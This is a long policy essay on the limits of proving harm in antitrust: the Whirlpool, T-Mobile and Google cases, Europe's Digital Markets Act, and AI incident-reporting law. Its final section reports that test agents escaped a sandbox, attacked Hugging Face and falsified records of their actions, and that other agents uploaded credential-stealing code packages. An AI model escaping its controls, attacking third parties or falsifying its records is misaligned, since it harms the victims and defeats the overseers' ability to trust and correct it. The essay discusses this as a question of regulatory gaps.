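Officials usually receive evidence of future harm as an economist's forecast. ProPublica reported in *These Professors Make More Than a Thousand Bucks an Hour Peddling Mega-Mergers* that Dennis Carlton, an economist at the University of Chicago, charged at least $1,350 an hour for such work in 2016. It estimated that he had made about $100 million in his career, including payments for his stake in the consulting firm now called Compass Lexecon. Richard Posner, the Chicago critic of the 1960s merger decisions, founded the firm with two colleagues in 1977, and AT&T soon hired him to help fight a breakup.

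Carlton worked for Whirlpool when it wanted to buy Maytag. The deal would leave three companies with more than 85% of sales of each main type of large appliance, but he argued that retailers could switch to LG or Samsung if Whirlpool raised prices. The Justice Department's staff and its outside economist, Carl Shapiro, wanted to block the merger, but the head of the Antitrust Division overruled them. LG and Samsung gained market share, as Carlton had expected, but not fast enough to prevent the price rises already described for dryers and dishwashers.

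In a price-fixing case over Apple's e-books, two economists from Compass Lexecon worked on opposite sides. Jonathan Baker, working for the states, estimated that the conspiracy had raised prices by 19%, and another expert for the plaintiffs put the total overcharge at about $300 million. Jonathan Orszag, working for Apple, started at about 15%, subtracted benefits he said consumers had received, and arrived at 1.9%, or $28 million. The judge threw out part of his report as "unmoored" from the facts. The states, which had paid Compass and Baker $1.2 million, sued Compass for breach of contract when they learned it was also working for Apple. Compass settled and returned some of the money. The judge's rejection of Orszag's calculation was not a finding of dishonesty, so even this case falls short of proven manipulation.

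Government agencies hire economists too, often from the same consulting firms. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FTC Resources and Support for Expert Witness Contracting Officer Representatives* (2023) notes that the agency had listed expert witness contracts as a "top risk" since 2017. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, and 13 attorneys general complained in a January 2025 letter to the Senate that outside experts could cost well over $25 million in a single monopoly case. A defendant can raise the agency's costs by adding witnesses. In MLex's *US FTC expert witness costs consistently higher than anticipated*, one official said the agency might have to hire several experts because the other side had produced six.

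Companies also accuse the government's experts of bias. Meta, which had six experts from Compass Lexecon (2025), asked the court to exclude the FTC's lead economist, Scott Hemphill. MLex's *Meta says US FTC expert had preconceived bias* reports that Hemphill and Tim Wu met FTC staff in 2019 to discuss a possible investigation of the company. Kim's (2025) *Meta Can't Nix FTC's Lead Econ Expert From Antitrust Trial* reports that Judge Boasberg allowed the testimony, partly because there was no jury for it to influence improperly.

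Judges seem able to tell good testimony from bad at least some of the time. In 2023 a judge in Boston gave no weight to three experts hired to defend an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue. *Antitrust Cancel Culture* (Rafkin and Kuykendall, 2021) tested the common complaint that opposing economists cancel each other out. Rafkin and Kuykendall read the rulings in 17 government merger cases decided since 2005 and found that judges relied on economic testimony in 15. The government won seven of the nine cases in which judges relied on that testimony most. Rafkin and Kuykendall had represented companies in merger cases, but their results do not obviously favour defendants.

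Their sample leaves out every merger that officials decided not to challenge. ProPublica cites a law firm's count that the government challenged seven of 10,250 mergers in 2015. The great majority were presumably harmless. But when officials approve a difficult deal, the economists' reports stay secret and the government loses access to the companies' price data. Orley Ashenfelter, who tested some of these forecasts by studying completed mergers, told ProPublica that "no one knows" how accurate the experts are.

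Under a flat ban on mergers that create very high market shares, Whirlpool would have gained nothing by paying economists for a forecast. Its economists would have had to argue about market definition instead, and companies have won that argument even after steep price increases. One drug company came to own the only two approved drugs for a heart defect in premature babies and raised the price of one of them more than tenfold. The FTC lost its case in 2010 because a federal judge accepted expert evidence that doctors did not choose between the drugs on price, and so found that the two were not in the same market. FTC commissioner Meador (2026), in *The Role of Economics in Antitrust Adjudication*, objected that the judge had discounted the company's own documents, which treated the drugs as competitors. He suggests that courts appoint neutral economists, which would help under either kind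 of rule.

### Promises made to win approval

Victor Marrero was the only judge in Rafkin and Kuykendall's sample who did not rely on the economists. In a group of states' challenge to T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, he dismissed the rival forecasts as "competing crystal balls" and relied instead on company documents and industry witnesses. This gave more weight to the promises of the companies and their allies.

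T-Mobile and Sprint were the third- and fourth-largest American mobile carriers. T-Mobile had promised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to give its customers the same or better rate plans for three years after the merger. The Justice Department wanted a new fourth carrier and arranged for Dish, a satellite television company, to become one. Dish agreed to buy Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost Mobile brand and 9.3 million customers, and to build a 5G network able to serve 70% of the population by June 2023. It would owe up to $2.2 billion if it missed the deadline, according to *Dish Details Deal to Become Fourth National Carrier* (Brome, 2019).

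In February 2020, Marrero accepted that the market shares made the merger presumptively unlawful, but found that the companies had rebutted the presumption, partly because he expected Dish to compete and T-Mobile to remain aggressive. That month, the economist Lawrence White (2020) predicted that customers would soon have only three national carriers, and pointed out that Dish had no telecom customers of its own.

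Dish announced in June 2023 that it had reached the 70% target. But the target measured how many people the network could reach, and Dish was losing customers. It had about 7 million by the end of 2024. In August 2025 its parent company, EchoStar, gave up on running a full network and moved Boost onto AT&T's (Brome, *Boost Mobile Gives up on Building Its Own Network*, 2025). Dish's wireless business filed for bankruptcy in June 2026 after a delay in selling its radio spectrum. The FCC has since let AT&T and SpaceX buy the licences for $40 billion in total, and a federal judge, at the Justice Department's request, released Dish from its promise to build a network (Law360, *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*). In November 2026 SpaceX was in talks to buy Boost, which still leases capacity from AT&T and T-Mobile (de Looper, *SpaceX's Boost Mobile talks still hinge on AT&T and T-Mobile*, 2026).

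The effect on prices is harder to judge. T-Mobile's pledge ran out in 2023, and the company raised prices on some older plans the next year. In July 2024 several senators cited the merger as a reason to be wary of another T-Mobile acquisition. But in *Competitive Effects of T-Mobile/Sprint*, Crandall and Hazlett (2025) examined prices, investment, service quality and profits after the merger and concluded that the data were consistent with gains for consumers. Both had previously defended the merger, arguing that it let T-Mobile use radio spectrum that Sprint had been wasting. They found that Dish had "no plausible pro-competitive impact".

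The answer depends partly on what counts as the price. If a household's data use rises from 20 to 40 gigabytes while its bill stays at $100, the price per gigabyte falls from $5 to $2.50, but the household saves nothing. An industry group has pointed to a 98% fall in the cost of a megabyte between 2012 and 2022, according to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile blamed for sky-high prices for consumers in the US*, but most of that decade came before the merger.

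Some phone customers have sued, alleging that the companies misled Marrero, but they have not proved it. Dish may have believed it could become a real competitor, but it could meet its deadline without winning any customers.

The companies used the promises to rebut the presumption, so only a flat prohibition would have made the promises irrelevant. If Crandall and Hazlett are right, a prohibition would have denied consumers the benefits. The Dish plan also had a structural goal, because the Justice Department wanted to keep four carriers. Dish kept the number at four for a few years but did not fill Sprint's role.

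### Years of litigation

Monopoly cases are slow enough for the market to change while the lawyers argue about it.

| Case | Complaint | Decision on liability | Remedy | Time from complaint to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | None; government dropped the case in January 1982 | None | 13 years without a result |
| AT&T | November 1974 | None; settled in January 1982 | Breakup, January 1984 | About 9 years |
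| Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | Final order, November 2002 | About 4½ years |
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | About 5 years |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | None; FTC appeal pending | No remedy |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025 | September 2026 | About 3½ years |

The table understates the delay because the conduct often began long before the complaint. Google bought DoubleClick, the basis of its advertising business for publishers, in 2008, fifteen years before the government sued over it.

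A long case delays the result, and the evidence can change in the meantime, as it did when TikTok rose during the Meta case. ChatGPT did not exist when the government filed its complaint in the Google search case, but Mehta cited competition from AI when he declined to ban payments for default placement. The defendant also keeps the benefit of its conduct while a case continues. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) reports that Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 alone to be the default search engine in Apple's browser.

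Defendants have an interest in delay, and Meador argues that wealthy ones press for legal standards that prolong litigation. But slow cases don't prove manipulation. In the IBM trial, the government itself took nearly three years to present its side. The Google search case took almost three years to reach trial and another eleven months to reach a decision.

A structural rule would have removed some of the work, such as measuring whether users were worse off, but not the argument over how to define the market, which took up much of the IBM case. Cases under the old structural merger rules could also be slow. The fight over the Los Angeles grocery chains, for example, took six years. Speed seems to depend more on which side loses by waiting. A company that has not yet completed a merger wants a quick answer, and the judge in the Henkel adhesives case gave one after a seven-day trial. A company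 accused of monopoly already has the market position it wants, so it has less to lose from delay.

### Company money in antitrust research

Companies can also influence what judges and officials count as harm. Starting in 1976, the law professor Henry Manne ran short economics courses for federal judges, with donations from companies and foundations. About 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' rulings before and after the course and found that those who attended then used more economic language and favoured more lenient antitrust enforcement.

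This is good evidence that the courses changed decisions, but it does not show that they misled anyone. The lecturers included Paul Samuelson, a liberal, as well as Milton Friedman. Judges may have learned that some practices they used to condemn were harmless. Business donors still had good reason to pay for the courses, whatever the lecturers' motives.

Direct funding of scholarship is harder to measure. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, listed 329 papers on policy questions of interest to Google and said the company had funded them in some way since 2005. The group said about two-thirds did not disclose the connection. Google called the report misleading because it counted authors whose institutions had received Google money even if the authors had not. The watchdog itself received money from Oracle, which was suing Google at the time. A funding link is weak evidence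 that the money changed a paper's conclusions, since companies may look for scholars who already agree with them.

In 2017, the think tank New America parted with its Open Markets team, which campaigned against monopolies, after the team's leader praised a European fine on Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company, and his family's foundation. It denied that Google was behind the decision and said the team's leader had refused to follow its standards of openness. The team became the Open Markets Institute, where Vaheesan now works. Opponents of large companies also have wealthy backers. In 2019, a group led by Chris Hughes, a Facebook co-founder who now favours breaking up the company, announced a $10 million fund for antimonopoly work.

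Much of this activity is open advocacy. During the review of T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, the International Center for Law & Economics sent the Justice Department a survey of 18 studies of mobile markets. The center acknowledged that the evidence could not settle the likely effects of any particular deal, but argued that it cast doubt on predictions of higher prices. Officials knew who had sent the survey and could read the studies.

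Companies would also have reason to fund research under a structural rule, and those just above a threshold would gain most from studies showing that it was too low. But they would have fewer chances to use that research, because lawmakers and agencies revise thresholds perhaps once a decade, while under a harm test a company can use a new study in its next case.

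## What happens after harm is proved: breakups, conduct orders and rules set in advance

After proving that a company broke antitrust law, the government still has to persuade a judge to order a remedy. A structural remedy, such as a breakup, changes what the company owns, while a conduct remedy changes how it behaves. The last breakup of a very large American company took effect in 1984, and the company had agreed to it.

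### The legal test for a breakup

In 1961 the Supreme Court called divestiture, the forced sale of part of a business, the "most drastic, but most effective" antitrust remedy, and held that hardship to the company was no reason to withhold it. The case concerned General Motors shares that the chemical company DuPont had bought. Courts have traditionally used divestiture to undo purchases like this one, and are more hesitant to split a company that grew from within.

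The federal appeals court in Washington set the current test for breakups in the 2001 Microsoft case. It had allowed a relaxed standard of proof on liability, but for a breakup it required "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the monopoly.

If Google would have kept 85% of searches without its illegal contracts, splitting the company would take away market share it had earned. If it would have kept only 50%, banning the contracts would let it keep much of what it gained unlawfully. Nobody can know what share it would have kept. Judges resolve that doubt against the company when deciding whether it broke the law, but largely in its favour when deciding whether to split it.

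The test can be met. Google argued that it requires proof that the company would have lost its monopoly without the illegal conduct, but Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that reading in his 2025 remedies ruling. Judges can also revisit a remedy. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a lower court to consider stronger measures against United Shoe Machinery because ten years of milder ones had not restored competition.

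### AT&T and Microsoft

Before 1984 AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone companies as well as the dominant long-distance network. The Justice Department accused it of using the local lines to obstruct competitors such as MCI, whose long-distance calls had to pass through them. In January 1982, late in the trial, AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies, which became seven regional companies two years later. After the split, the local companies would have no long-distance business to favour. The settlement also required them to give every long-distance carrier equal connections.

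Competition did follow, and AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s. Robert Crandall, the economist who later co-wrote the favourable study of the T-Mobile merger, reviewed the main breakups in American antitrust and thought this was the only one with clear benefits. He argued that the equal connections could have achieved those benefits without the breakup.

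The AT&T breakup was unusually easy to carry out because the local companies were already separate subsidiaries with their own territories. Even so, Judge Harold Greene spent twelve years ruling on their requests to enter other businesses, until Congress replaced the settlement in 1996. Two of the regional companies then grew by merger, and by early 2006 they had bought AT&T and MCI.

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft in June 2000 to split into an operating-system company and an applications company. A year later, the appeals court upheld his main finding of monopoly but cancelled the breakup, because he had held no evidentiary hearing on remedies and had not properly explained his decision. The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, stopped asking for a breakup and settled.

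The settlement barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to disclose technical information that other firms' programs needed to work with Windows. Microsoft was so slow to produce usable documentation that the court extended parts of the five-year order until 2011. None of this revived Netscape, whose browser had almost disappeared by then. Some lawyers believe the order kept Microsoft from using Windows to crush Google while it was still small, which is plausible but hard to test.

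### The two Google rulings

Mehta, in the search case, and Judge Leonie Brinkema, in the advertising technology case, refused to break up Google. Brinkema's case concerned DFP, an ad server that websites use to manage the advertising space they sell, and AdX, an exchange that auctions the space to advertisers.

| | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct found illegal | Exclusive contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers | Tying AdX to DFP, so that websites wanting the exchange had to use the server |
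| Breakup sought | Sale of the Chrome browser, and of Android after five years if competition had not recovered | Sale of AdX, publication of DFP's final auction code, and a later sale of the rest of DFP if needed |
| Main orders | No exclusive contracts; yearly freedom to change defaults; sharing of some search data; supply of search results and ads to rivals | Connections to rival tools; equal treatment of rivals in bidding; sharing of auction data |
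| Duration sought | Up to 10 years | 15 years |
| Duration ordered | 6 years | 6 years |

#### Chrome and the payments to Apple

About 20% of American searches start in copies of Chrome that users installed themselves, and Chrome sends them to Google by default. A new owner could choose a different default. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that selling Chrome would move about 7% of the market to competitors.

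Mehta thought this gain was too small to justify the risk. Google had not used Chrome to impose its illegal contracts, and the quality of its search engine had also helped Google keep its monopoly. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States. The browser also relies on Google's systems for sign-in, storage and security, so he doubted that a buyer could run it as well as Google does.

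The government also wanted to ban nearly all payments for default placement, which Chipty estimated could move 31% of searches. Mehta found that figure speculative, though he accepted that the payments discouraged phone and browser companies from switching. He worried that under a ban Apple would either choose a weaker search engine and annoy its customers, or keep Google and receive nothing. An Apple executive testified that Google was still the best choice. If Apple kept it, Google would save billions of dollars a year and could spend the money extending its lead. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing its payments would put it out of business.

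The data sharing that Mehta did order may have a modest effect. He cited a study led by the economist Hunt Allcott, which estimated that access to Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing's users click on results from 23.5% to 24.8% and increase Bing's market share by only about one percent. The study covered desktop computers, and Mehta expected a larger benefit on phones, where Bing is much weaker.

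#### AI as a future competitor

No witness at the 2023 search trial called AI chatbots a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. In response, Judge Mehta extended his order to Google's Gemini app, so that Google could not buy its chatbot the exclusive position it had bought for its search engine. He also changed the definition of a competitor so that AI developers such as OpenAI could apply for Google's search data.

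But he cited AI as a reason to leave the payments alone. Investors who once avoided search were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that might challenge it, and he hoped Google would not simply outbid better products for distribution. Yet when he explained in the same opinion why Google's own milder proposals were inadequate, he wrote that AI had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics". Google's AI summaries had increased its American searches by 1.5% to 2%.

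Mehta's decision not to ban the payments therefore depended partly on a forecast, while his findings about the market at the time supported a ban. He did promise to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*, Montoya (2026) reports that Brinkema gave AI a different role. She thought it could "threaten the stability and growth" of the advertising that AdX and DFP sell. This suggests that the market might shrink, presumably because people who get answers from a chatbot visit fewer websites, but not that a rival to AdX will appear. Brinkema acknowledged that AI's effect was less advanced in this market than in search.

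#### Why Google kept AdX

The Justice Department had reason to expect a better result in the advertising case. Google had used AdX and DFP, unlike Chrome, to break the law. It had also acquired DFP by buying DoubleClick, although Brinkema had not found that purchase illegal. In a brief, Justice Department lawyers warned that conduct rules would turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats" who would have to make Google act against its own interests.

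Montoya, who criticises the ruling, reports that Brinkema thought a sale was too complex and that connecting rival tools and sharing data could achieve the same thing. Brinkema agreed with Google that courts do not order divestiture for illegal tying. The government had also found no buyer. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business, which is how most acquisitions work.

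Montoya objects that Brinkema gave too little weight to evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair practice with another. If Google does this again, a conduct order will work only if its enforcers catch each new practice. Brinkema appointed a monitor but rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation.

Under the order, AdX must send bids to competing ad servers. Google must also connect both tools to Prebid, open-source software that lets websites take bids from many exchanges at once. Montoya expects the six years to amount to about five because Google must first set up the systems. The Department of Justice (2025) had alleged more than 15 years of anticompetitive conduct.

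### The dispute over the remedies

Both sides claimed some success in the advertising case. The Department of Justice (2026) called the ruling "a significant victory" and pointed out that Google had made further concessions during and after the remedies trial. Google welcomed the court's refusal to break up its advertising tools, which the company said help small businesses find customers.

In Hendrix's *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (2026), Barry Lynn, who leads the Open Markets Institute, called the judges' rulings cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton, a former antitrust enforcer, put more blame on the government. He thought its lawyers had concentrated on proving that Google broke the law and had not recruited enough engineers to answer Google's claim that separating the systems was nearly impossible. He also asked why separating Google's advertising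 tools would take so long if AI makes rewriting software as easy as the company's own advertising suggests.

Kshirsagar's explanation fits the rulings better than Lynn's. Mehta complained that the government had offered no proof that a sale of Android was feasible, and even the government's own expert, Chipty, said the proposal seemed to go too far. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* offers a stronger defence of Mehta's caution, arguing that AI had changed the search market faster than the court could act. A judge who broke up Google on the evidence of the 2023 trial would not have considered chatbots. But a company can nearly always point to some new technology by the time a long case ends, and Google still had no real rival in search when Mehta ruled.

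US agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, including the FTC's case against Meta, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

Neither Google case is finished. Google has appealed the search verdict, arguing that it won by competing on merit. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the verdict and stop the revenue-sharing payments. In October 2026, state officials told the court that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with its illegal gains, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

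Google is also appealing in the advertising case. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers suing Google in New York have asked their judge not to postpone the trial during the appeal. In September the Justice Department left open whether it would appeal the decision not to order a breakup.

After the search order, Google and the government spent three months disputing the wording of the judgment, and Mehta remarked in a December 2025 opinion that the devil was in the details. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in October 2026 Google complained that the government wanted measures beyond what he had ordered.

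### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The European Union adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022, largely because officials thought cases against individual companies took too long. The European Commission can enforce the duties of gatekeepers without proving harm or defining a market, a step that takes up much of an American case.

The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two conditions. The company must have had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue for three years, or be worth at least €75 billion. It must also offer a listed type of service, such as a search engine, app store or social network, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. A company that meets both conditions has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide whether to designate it. A designated company has six months to comply.

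A company that meets the numerical thresholds can still argue that it is not a gatekeeper. The Commission has accepted this argument for some services, including Gmail and Microsoft's Bing. But the company can't dispute the market definition or claim that its practices are efficient. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, argued that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms and that most of ByteDance's value came from China, but an EU court rejected its case in 2024.

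The Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers in September 2023, and added Booking in 2024. Gatekeepers may not rank their own services above competitors' or combine personal data from different services without consent. They must let users remove preinstalled apps and install apps from other stores. They must also tell the Commission about every planned purchase of a digital company, including those too small to be reported under American thresholds, but the Commission needs other powers to block a purchase.

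#### What changed for users

The duties took effect in March 2024, and some changes came quickly. Epic, which had failed to persuade American courts to make Apple accept competing app stores, opened one on European iPhones that August. Aloha, a small browser company, reported that its EU users more than tripled in the first month after Apple began showing people a choice of browsers. Aloha had very few users to begin with, though, and Apple's Safari kept its lead.

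The Act has also had drawbacks. Apple delayed several new features in Europe, including some AI tools, and blamed the Act. Google says the changes it made to hotel and flight results led fewer customers to book directly. Both companies oppose the Act and have an interest in emphasising its drawbacks, but Apple's customers did have to wait for the features.

#### Complying on paper

Companies first tried to get around the thresholds. Apple told the Commission that Safari was three browsers, one each for phones, tablets and computers, and that only one was large enough to count. The Commission treated them as a single service. The Act also forbids companies from dividing up a service to avoid the thresholds.

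Companies then complied in ways that discouraged people from using their new rights. Apple opened iPhones to other app stores in 2024 but introduced a fee of €0.50 for each yearly installation above the first million. Under the original terms, the developer of a free app with 10 million yearly installations would have owed €4.5 million, even if the app earned nothing. Developers could avoid the fee by staying on Apple's old terms, which did not let them use other stores.

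Meta offered Europeans a choice between personalised advertising and a monthly fee. The American case against Meta showed that almost nobody paid, which suggests the choice changed little. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million over this arrangement and Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Meta later agreed to offer a free version with less personalised advertising.

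These fines were a fraction of earlier European penalties against the two companies, as Hirst and Crofts (2026) note in *EU antitrust chief uses US visit to warn against power politics*. The largest investigations of Google and Apple were still unfinished in April 2026, two years after the duties took effect.

One difficulty is that the Act requires effective compliance. When Apple allows other app stores but charges developers who use them, the Commission has to judge whether the fee makes the right to use them worthless. That requires evidence about how developers and users respond, so the Commission still has to do some of the analysis of a harm test after designation. The company can no longer dispute the market definition, but it can dispute whether its changes are effective.

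#### The American objections

In March 2026 FTC chair Andrew Ferguson accused the EU of "hostility toward American firms" and of believing that size is bad in itself. The thresholds do not mention nationality, but five of the first six designated companies were American. Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, had said in 2021 that it should focus on the five largest American companies and perhaps Alibaba. Legislators who choose a threshold usually know which companies will fall above it, so they can aim a size-based rule at particular firms without naming them.

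Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, has rejected the charge and told American executives that the rules were not up for negotiation. Designating companies by size is also easy to justify, because a duty to open an app store matters little if few people use the store. Neither argument shows whether the duties help consumers enough to justify their costs.

### The rules on abuse of dominance

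Europe still brings case-by-case proceedings under its older ban on abuse of dominance. In September 2025 the Commission used it to fine Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, having found much the same favouritism between Google's tools as the American court did. The Commission gave Google 60 days to propose a way to end its conflicts of interest and left open the option of a breakup, according to Digiday's *Google, the 'Teflon monopolist,' braces for even more challenges*.

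New EU guidelines on abuse of dominance came into force on September 3, 2026. The next day, competition chief Ribera promised "relevant and sharp" enforcement that would treat companies alike regardless of origin (Hirst, 2026, *EU competition chief promises 'sharp' antitrust enforcement with new guidelines*). In a 2024 draft of the guidelines, the Commission proposed a rebuttable presumption of harm for certain practices by dominant companies, such as requiring customers to buy only from them. The Commission would still have had to prove dominance first, which the Digital Markets Act does not require.

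### Acting before rivals disappear

Once rules set in advance exist, they apply much sooner than a court order. A designated gatekeeper has six months to comply, whereas the search case took almost five years to produce a remedy. But the Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to the first compliance date, slightly longer than the search case took to reach trial.

Legislators also relied on earlier cases to decide what the EU's 2022 Digital Markets Act should forbid. The ban on favouring one's own services followed a 2017 decision against Google's shopping service, and the limits on combining data resemble a 2019 German order against Facebook. Legislators could act before harm in the next case because officials had spent years investigating similar conduct, but officials had no such experience with AI chatbots. The Act's list of covered services includes search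 engines and virtual assistants but has no category for chatbots, and ChatGPT launched four weeks after the Act came into force.

This supports a narrow argument for acting early. A court may be unable to bring back competitors that have left a market, but it can help competitors in a neighbouring market that is still open. Mehta treated helping them as one of his main tasks. The prospect of an order had some effect even before he issued one. A few weeks before the remedies hearing, Google released three Android partners from terms that had restricted their use of rival AI assistants.

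## Judging AI by proven harm: the evidence required and its gaps

Several laws that now apply to AI resemble the consumer harm test in antitrust. Some determine whether officials can punish a company, while others determine whether it must tell officials that something went wrong, which affects how much evidence will be available the next time.

### The FTC and the review generator

The FTC polices unfair business practices as well as antitrust violations. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency must establish three things before it can call a practice unfair: that the practice has substantially injured consumers or is likely to, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

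In September 2024 the FTC applied this test to Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, one of which wrote customer reviews with very little input from the user. The agency alleged that subscribers could produce thousands of fake reviews, that offering the service was unfair, and that it gave dishonest businesses the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled without admitting liability and agreed not to offer any AI product that could generate reviews or testimonials, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*.

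Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the case. By December 2025, Ferguson was chair, and he and Mark Meador were the only members of the five-seat commission. They set the order aside, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports.

The two commissioners found no empirical or qualitative evidence of substantial injury, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that the original complaint did not allege that users had posted the false reviews. The new majority also held that a company that supplies a tool is responsible only if it knows, or has reason to know, that customers will use the tool unlawfully.

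To meet that standard, FTC lawyers would probably have to match text from Rytr's servers with reviews on shopping sites and show that some shoppers had relied on them. That is a lot of work for a modest harm, and few shoppers ever learn that a false review cost them money. But the 2024 order may have protected very few people, because honest customers could use Rytr to write honest reviews and dishonest ones could have switched to any general chatbot.

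The statute and the complaint were the same in both decisions, but the commissioners had changed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration also told the FTC to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and Inside Privacy describes the Rytr decision as the first FTC action to carry out that instruction. The word "likely" in the unfairness test allowed both readings, as "may" in the Clayton Act did in merger law. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the FTC has promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive customers about what their AI can do.

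### A break-in that injured nobody

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped the test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. The test involved about 1,200 agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own), and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some falsified records of their actions.

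The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report any "serious incident" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported this incident, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains why the Act may not have required it to.

An incident is serious under the Act if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody died or fell ill because of the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and nothing on the public record points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. Property here seems to mean physical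 objects, and the attack damaged none.

The gap looks accidental. EU legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and added the section on general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared, without adapting the definition. The Commission has tried to close the gap in its guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Its examples include a model copying its own parameters out of a secure system, so it apparently means to cover attacks by models as well as attacks on them. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording, but neither document binds a court.

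The Act's coverage of models is also uncertain, because it essentially applies to models on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 during the incident, was also involved. LawAI argues that Sol's role was enough to bring the whole incident under the Act, including what the internal model did, because a model's contribution can be indirect. If OpenAI had been testing only internal models, its duty to report would have been much less certain.

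The developer makes the first judgement on all of these questions. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the episode, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The company may have been reading an unclear definition in good faith.

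It is also unclear whether anyone could punish a developer for such a break-in. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans unauthorised access to computers, and the victims could easily show such access. But a court would have to decide what a company intended when its agents did the hacking. LawAI thinks prosecutors should test the argument and Congress should extend the statute to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

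### What California developers have to report

California's Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law has four categories:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
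- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if it causes death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, if a foreign government stole the weights of an American company's best model, the company would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. If a person used a model to plan a chemical attack that killed 20 people and injured 20 more, the attack would apparently fall outside all four of the law's categories of reportable incident, because it would be too small to count as catastrophic and would involve neither theft nor loss of control. The category for deception requires no injury, but a developer has to judge whether the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, and LawAI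 doubts that any developer can do so with confidence. The law also applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and public data do not show whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach was above that threshold.

When an incident qualifies, the developer must give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not authorise the state office to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The largest developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not anyone has been injured. But they decide how much to assess, so a developer that assesses less has less to report.

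American merger law has a similar weakness, as unreported purchases of dialysis clinics showed. SB 53's threshold is harder to defend than merger law's exemption for small deals, because theft of a powerful model's weights could lead to serious harm months later, when it is too late to respond.

After the Hugging Face breach, an executive order told California officials to recommend amendments, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. LawAI proposes that developers report stolen weights, a model's escape from their controls and autonomous cyberattacks, whether or not harm results. It also proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, since they cannot report incidents they do not detect.

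| Rule | Required showing | Who judges first | What would not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC ban on unfair practices | Substantial injury, actual or likely, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and benefits do not outweigh | FTC commissioners | The mere possibility that customers will misuse a tool |
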